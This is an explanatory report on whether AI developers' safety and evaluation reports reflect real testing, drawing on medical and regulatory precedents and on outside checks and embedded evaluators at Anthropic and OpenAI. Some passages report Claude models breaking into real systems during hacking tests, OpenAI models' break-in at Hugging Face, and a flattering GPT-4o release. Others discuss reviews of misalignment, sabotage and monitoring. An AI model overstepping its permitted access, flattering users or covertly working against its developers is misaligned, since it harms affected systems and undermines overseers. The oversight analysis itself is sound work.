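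The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, calls these *symbolic structures*, because they show attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. In *Working Law* (2016), she argues that judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance, so the regulated companies helped define what the law required. She calls this *legal endogeneity*.

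Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule*, using federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked. Judges were especially likely to defer when a case depended on something they couldn't observe. An official deciding whether Fernhill's testing was "state of the art" is in much the same position, since the EU Code defines that phrase partly by what developers accept as good practice.

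Symbolic structures can have real effects, however. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did most to increase the share of women and Black men in management, while diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least.

### What a reporting checklist did for medical trials

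CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM, is a checklist for reporting randomized trials. More than 600 journals endorse it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

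One of the five was allocation concealment, meaning that whoever enrolls patients cannot foresee which treatment the next patient will get. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately, with a 99% confidence interval of 25% to 161%. If 30% of reports elsewhere described it, about 54% in endorsing journals would. Reports in endorsing journals were also about 60% more likely to explain how researchers had generated the random sequence and chosen the number of patients, but they were no better at describing the treatment itself.

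None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, so careful journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the reviewers had led CONSORT's development. But endorsement was often only a line in a journal's instructions to authors, and the effect might be larger if editors enforced CONSORT.

Some journals make authors submit a completed checklist. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, compared the checklists for 12 trials with the published papers. Six used the wrong version. Of the other six, only one matched its paper on all six items checked. In one trial, the authors had ticked the box for allocation concealment, but the paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly for each participant. Blanco and colleagues suggest that a completed checklist may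 leave editors "falsely reassured". The sample was only 12 trials, though, so the true share of checklists without problems could be as high as 38%.

Reports can also make research look worse than it was. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares et al., 2004) compared the published reports of 58 cancer trials with their protocols. All 58 trials had concealed the allocation properly, but only about four in ten of the papers reported it. A low STREAM score, like a high one, is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer tested.

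### What registration changed

Researchers fill in a checklist when they already know the result, but they enter a trial in a public registry before it starts, naming the main outcome they will measure. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005, partly to stop researchers from quietly switching to whichever outcome looks best.

Many trials changed their main outcome even after registering it. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found that only 147 of 323 trials were adequately registered. In 46 of those 147, the main outcome in the published paper differed from the one in the registry. Of the 23 cases where the direction of the change could be determined, 19 favored a statistically significant result.

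The COMPare project then tried to correct such switches as they happened. For six weeks in 2015, a team led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre checked every new trial in five leading medical journals against its registry entry or earlier protocol. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) reports that, on average, the 67 papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to declare such changes.

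Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, objected that COMPare ignored later amendments and treated early registry entries as a gold standard, even though those entries are often vague or out of date. This may explain some of the discrepancies, but not why authors failed to mention the changes.

Registration may still have done a lot of good. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome publicly in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed around 2000 too, but a drop from 57% to 8% is hard to explain unless some of the earlier successes came from researchers' freedom to choose the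 outcome.

A registry entry constrains researchers in a way a checklist can't, because they commit to it before they know which outcome will look best. The medical evidence is a reason to require pre-registration, which STREAM doesn't do, and to pay someone to compare each report with the registered plan.

### Do process rules improve real outcomes?

Completeness is only a means to an end. Several studies of management-based rules have measured pollution, injuries or deaths instead.

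Some studies link safety planning and certification to better outcomes. In the 1990s, about a dozen US states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, usually without requiring them to carry the plans out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories and found that those required to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, and the factories reported their own releases. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel) found about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses at American workplaces after they had their safety management certified.

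Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program adopted common management codes after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' American plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. A companion paper by the same economists found that members' plants had about 69% fewer accidents. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. The harm from a hospital break-in would also fall mainly on outsiders, so pollution is the more worrying comparison for AI.

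How an organization adopts a procedure also matters. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes eight hospitals that introduced a short checklist and had their surgical teams trained to use it. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later required its hospitals to publish how often they used such checklists, and the hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% after the checklists were introduced, a change that chance could explain. Neither study had a control group, and Ontario's death rate had less room to fall. But Ontario's compliance figures would look the same if some teams had ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

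The best-designed of these studies, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), examined pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. It randomly selected about half of several hundred factories for a different arrangement, in which auditors were assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. Auditors in both groups reported under the same pollution rules but were chosen, paid and checked differently.

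### AI reports that look complete

Several groups score AI companies' documents, and most of them have to grade what the documents say. Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a commitment is present in a company's safety framework, not how good it is, and that documented commitments may not match practice. Staufer and colleagues, who also scored only disclosure, rated two documents that Meta published on Llama 3 in July 2024, a paper and a shorter model card. The paper averaged 1.11 out of 2 and the card 0.78, although both describe the same family of models, so a company could raise its score by that much without running another test.

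An entry can also be filled in and still be nearly useless. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they reviewed mentioned limitations, but usually in general terms, without linking them to particular choices of method. Readers learn nothing from "Our evaluations may not capture all risks," but if they read that the time limit stopped the model on a third of the tasks, they know the score is probably too low.

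In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. His examples included Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed and colleagues also criticized a few months later for leaving out human results. This criticism applies less well to OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, which published its thresholds for biology.

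The 2026 critiques concern emphasis and argument more than missing facts. Besides the finding on undermined safety research, Simula objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 gave too little prominence to two other declines. The model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Simula saw similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tended to agree that the risk was low but found the report's argument for that conclusion far from adequate.

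Stelling and colleagues make a similar complaint about the frameworks behind these reports. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance had the widest gap between the median company (20%) and the best practice found among its peers (75%). The frameworks may currently work better as tools for a company's own learning than as promises that outsiders can enforce.

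Developers can reasonably answer some of this. Anthropic found its own preset thresholds too ambiguous to determine how dangerous a model was, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. But a company can still name the person who decides and give internal auditors a role while the science is uncertain.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too heavily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results. It had no specific test for flattery. This was a problem of behavior rather than dangerous capability, but even a complete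 report on those tests would have supported the wrong decision.

### The man who wrote OpenAI's safety reports

On October 3, 2026, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. This work gave him close knowledge of what OpenAI's documents contained and how staff produced them.

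Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes an employee whose main complaint was about pace and culture. He argued that OpenAI looks for problems and then adds safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, are growing as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster, but wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

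OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed tighter security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring during training.

The company had recent evidence for this. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) adds that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agent activity. Testing that stops a launch is clearly not just for show. However, OpenAI took these steps after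 a very public failure, so they don't establish what it would have done otherwise.

Robinson's account is one person's testimony, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Some online critics argued that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold. His central claim is hard to check from outside, but it is consistent with Power's account of decoupling, because a company can publish a long and accurate report on each model while the people who wrote it lack the time to change how it works. Robinson thought the debate had to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside companies, but he concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

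### What is hard to fake?

Readers can look for entries that a company would struggle to produce, or would rather not publish, unless its testing really mattered.

The best evidence that testing works is a result that changed a launch decision. Suppose Fernhill's tests have a 20% chance of finding a problem serious enough to delay any given launch. The chance of 12 launches in a row without a delay is then 0.8¹², or about 7%, so a long unbroken run should make readers suspicious. But a model report usually accompanies a release, so a canceled model may never get one, and the public record would then lack the best evidence. A standard could fix this by requiring a short notice for every launch that a developer delays, restricts or cancels because of a test.

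STREAM already requires developers to disclose whether staff disagreed about the results. A standard could also require them to attach the dissenters' own written reasons. If OpenAI had published the testers' doubts about GPT-4o beside its good scores, readers would have known where to look for problems. A company can still assign the work to people who rarely object, so dissenters also need a protected way to write to the regulator directly.

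**Predictions that failed.** STREAM requires a forecast of how far performance could rise after release, but nobody has to return to it later. A company that never reports a wrong forecast is probably either not checking or using ranges so wide that they can't fail. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007) discuss in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, makes wide ranges costly. For a 90% range from *l* to *u*, the penalty is

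$$(u-l)+20d$$

where *d* is how far the result falls outside the range. Suppose Fernhill predicts that its next model will score between 46% and 56% on its biology test, and the model scores 58%. The penalty is 10 + 40 = 50. A company that had predicted "5% to 95%" would have been right and paid 90. Fernhill could still cheat by testing the next model less thoroughly to bring its score back into the range, so the rule works only alongside a duty on elicitation.

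| Sign of substance | What a standard can require | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A result changed a decision | A notice for each delayed, restricted or canceled launch | Describe a commercial delay as a safety decision |
| Staff disagreed | Dissenters' own words, and a protected route to the regulator | Choose agreeable staff |
| A prediction failed | Dated numerical forecasts, with a penalty score in the next report | Steer the next result |
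| Limitations are specific | The likely direction and size of each error | List only minor errors |
| The report matches the plan | Pre-registration and a comparison by someone else | Register a vague plan |

Rules that make a company publish these things can't make its managers pay attention to a bad result. Readers also can't tell from the published text whether a dissent is complete or a delay had the stated cause. The Gujarat experiment suggests that honesty depends heavily on whether someone with access, whom the company neither chose nor paid, might repeat the measurement.

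## Can outsiders reproduce what a developer has documented?

In Gujarat, someone could check an auditor's figure by measuring the factory's pollution again. Outsiders checking an AI developer's result have to decide how much of the work to repeat. They can re-analyze the developer's transcripts, rerun its test on the same model, rebuild the test from the report's description, or examine the same claim with a new test.

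### Four ways to check a result

Suppose outsiders doubt Fernhill's hacking result, in which its model explained the flaws in 41 of 100 code excerpts.

| Check | What Fernhill must document | What outsiders need | Errors they can catch | Errors they will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Every run, the grading rules, any answers it excluded | The transcripts, but not the model | Miscounts, bad grading, unreported refusals | Runs that Fernhill withheld; abilities that weak elicitation never brought out |
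| Rerun | Answer key, software, settings, exact model version | The same model and the private excerpts | Invented scores, lucky runs, one-off technical faults | Faults in the excerpts, the software or the threshold |
| Rebuild | How it found, chose and graded the excerpts, and how it elicited the model | The same model, but not the private excerpts | A slanted choice of excerpts, software faults, gaps in the report | A test of the wrong skill |
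| New test | The threat model, the claim and the threshold | The model, ideally without safeguards, and time | A test of the wrong skill | Mistakes that both sides make, such as assuming the wrong attacker |

Re-analysis takes the least work of any form of reproduction. If Fernhill's grading model had rejected six correct answers because they used another name for the flaw, anyone who read the transcripts could correct the score to 47. They might also notice that the tested model ran out of time on many excerpts, but they couldn't tell how well it would have done with more time.

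A rerun would settle whether Fernhill got 41. But the more exactly outsiders copy a test, the more of its faults they copy. If Fernhill's software cuts off every answer after one page, a rerun with the same software will produce the same low score, and the match will look like evidence that the test was sound.

Outsiders who rebuild the test write their own software and collect their own excerpts, so they would probably avoid that fault. They would also find out how good Fernhill's report is, because if a competent team can't build a similar test from it, the report must leave out something important.

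A new test requires the least documentation from Fernhill, though it takes everyone else the most work. Only a new test could reveal that the gang can get in by sending convincing emails instead of exploiting software flaws.

How large a gap between two results should worry anyone depends on the type of check. On Fernhill's biology test, the model had an even chance on 28 of the 100 questions and never varied on the rest. If outsiders run the same 100 questions once, only luck on those 28 can separate their score from Fernhill's score on a single run. The standard error of the difference is

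$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.070}{100}}\approx 3.7\text{ points}$$

so a gap of more than about 7 points would be surprising. If they write 100 new questions by the same recipe, luck in the choice of questions matters too. The standard error rises to √(2 × 0.246 / 100), or 7.0 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 14. A ten-point gap is therefore good evidence of a problem in a rerun and weak evidence in a rebuild.

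If outsiders get a higher score than the developer reported, the gap is too large to be chance, and their grading is sound, then the developer understated what the model can do. A lower score may only mean that the outsiders put less effort into elicitation.

### What have real checks found?

METR (2026) re-analyzed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR was more concerned about the survey's small sample and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

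METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of what the review found.

Re-analysis also depends on the developer handing over the right files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling files for METR in August found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which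 included a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An outsider could have reviewed all of the original 141,000 transcripts without error and still missed the fourth incident, which came to light because Anthropic had to gather its records for someone else.

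In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, the model solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different set of the problems. Any of these could explain the gap even if OpenAI's claim was true, and a full report of how OpenAI ran its test would have let readers work out which did.

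Even government testers' figures can change between publications. For example, GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench rose from 21.4% to 24%. If both figures have a standard error of 0.9 points, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, so the setup quite likely changed slightly.

New tests have exposed problems that a rerun would have repeated. For example, SecureBio's retest of o3 and o1 revealed a difference that OpenAI's easier version of the test had hidden. But a new test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

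METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. It had seen the model make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, and it also relied on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. This judgment is reasonable, but it rests on much more than the 38 tasks.

### What gets in the way?

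The most obvious obstacle to rerunning a test is that its questions may be private. Sending them to outsiders risks a leak, so the developer may prefer to have outsiders run the test on its premises. The supporting software can also be private, as Simula found with some of Anthropic's benchmark results.

The model itself may also change. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may alter a model considerably during a 20-business-day testing period, so evaluators may test something quite different from what the public gets. The developer may later replace the released version as well. Replication requires access to one fixed version, even after newer ones have replaced it.

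After a release, outsiders can test a model for as long as they like, but they usually have access only to the public version, not to a "helpful-only" version without refusal training. Developers have good reason to be careful with helpful-only models, since a dishonest evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. Limits on how many questions a user can send may also prevent outsiders from collecting enough answers for a meaningful result.

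Evaluators who get the right version of a model before its release may not get enough time to test it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own supporting software or repeat failed runs. They therefore have little chance of rebuilding an existing test, though they can rerun it.

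METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half of what the EU Code considers enough for most tests. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mostly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR could have noticed an error in those scores only if it conflicted with something else METR knew.

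Transcripts may also contain dangerous material, such as details about a pathogen or a way around a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting whatever isn't central to the result and restricting the riskiest files to evaluators with strong security. Other industries use supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of the files each visitor opens.

Cost is a further obstacle, especially for long agent tasks and for human uplift studies, where outsiders would have to find new participants.

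### How much access is enough?

The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues separate access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe match the Code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

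| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Might suit | Checks it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Put questions to it and read the answers | Brief assertions, such as yes or no | A minor update or a low-risk model | New test |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train it further and see some of its internal signals | Methods, number of questions, uncertainty | A large jump in capability | Rebuild, new test |
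| AL3, white-box | See and change all of its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the result | All four |

Charnock and colleagues don't link their levels to types of checking, but their lists suggest the matches in the last column. Oddly, re-analysis becomes possible only at the highest level, even though it requires no access to the model, because transcripts count as comprehensive information. A developer could easily share transcripts without exposing the model's internals, and Charnock and colleagues accept that people should pick and choose from their taxonomy.

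At AL1, evaluators might get only an assurance from the developer. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was more useful than no information, but METR could not check it.

One kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another, or for a lack of time. An evaluator who knows everything about a model's training data may still miss a hidden behavior that is visible only in the model's internal signals, and an evaluator with a week won't finish reading a thousand pages of documentation. Some kinds of access save time, however. If evaluators can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate its performance from fewer runs. But they might also use those probabilities to work out the model's size and design, which the developer wants to keep secret.

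### What METR saw and the public didn't

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, and two METR reviews show how much an outsider's view can depend on access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

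Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions made the company look better, whatever the reason for them.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on that report and describe it as fairly lightweight. They did not repeat any of Anthropic's tests, so the review falls short of even a re-analysis of transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

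METR had much fuller access for its second review, on the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

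METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

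Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they can't judge for themselves whether the models crossed the threshold. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also listed public and private evidence separately when it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### Evaluators inside the companies

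In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Evaluators used to test mostly the final versions of models shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage much earlier, while only the company is using it. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to problems, which outsiders can't learn by querying the model.

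Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

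The six team members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms are clearly better than those of the misalignment review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement.

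OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The company announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. The other two organizations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

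| Evaluator | Subject | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
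| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards | Independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's project comes closest to checking documented tests. Its staff can read selected internal tests, a large number of old transcripts, and the models' raw written reasoning, which would allow re-analysis. They can also run some tests of their own. But all four projects at OpenAI concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them. None reruns OpenAI's biology or hacking tests, so this program will not directly check the numbers in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra.

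Critics think OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the evaluators have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees can point out what an outside evaluator is missing.

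OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of groups, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but agrees that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

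### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A check improves safety only if somebody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations since March 2023, which contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models. Using the developers' own safety frameworks as a guide, the researchers classed 211 of these findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

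For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazard findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the warnings in the 86%. A developer may fix a problem without crediting whoever found it, or keep quiet about a fix so that attackers can't learn from it. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts shows that working with an outsider can prompt a serious response. But outsiders can't tell a silent fix from no fix. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures, like those in other industries, for responding to findings, correcting problems and verifying the corrections. A reporting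 standard could at least require developers to answer each significant finding in their next model report.

### How independent are the outsiders?

The usual worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them, and several evaluators avoid such payment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and METR worked unpaid on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

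An evaluator that takes no payment from a company still depends on it for access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. To address this, Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

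Goodfire's case is less clear. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is better treated more as help for OpenAI than as a check on it.

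Another objection is that the company can influence the text, as Anthropic could with METR's summary of Mythos 5.1. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but the public may learn only that a relevant fact exists.

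EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access. This criticism applies especially to embedded evaluators, whose conclusions are hard to reproduce. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can re-analyze the redacted evidence on AI research, just as nobody outside Fernhill can rerun its private excerpts. A company could reduce this problem by giving two evaluators the same files and having each reach a conclusion before seeing the other's.
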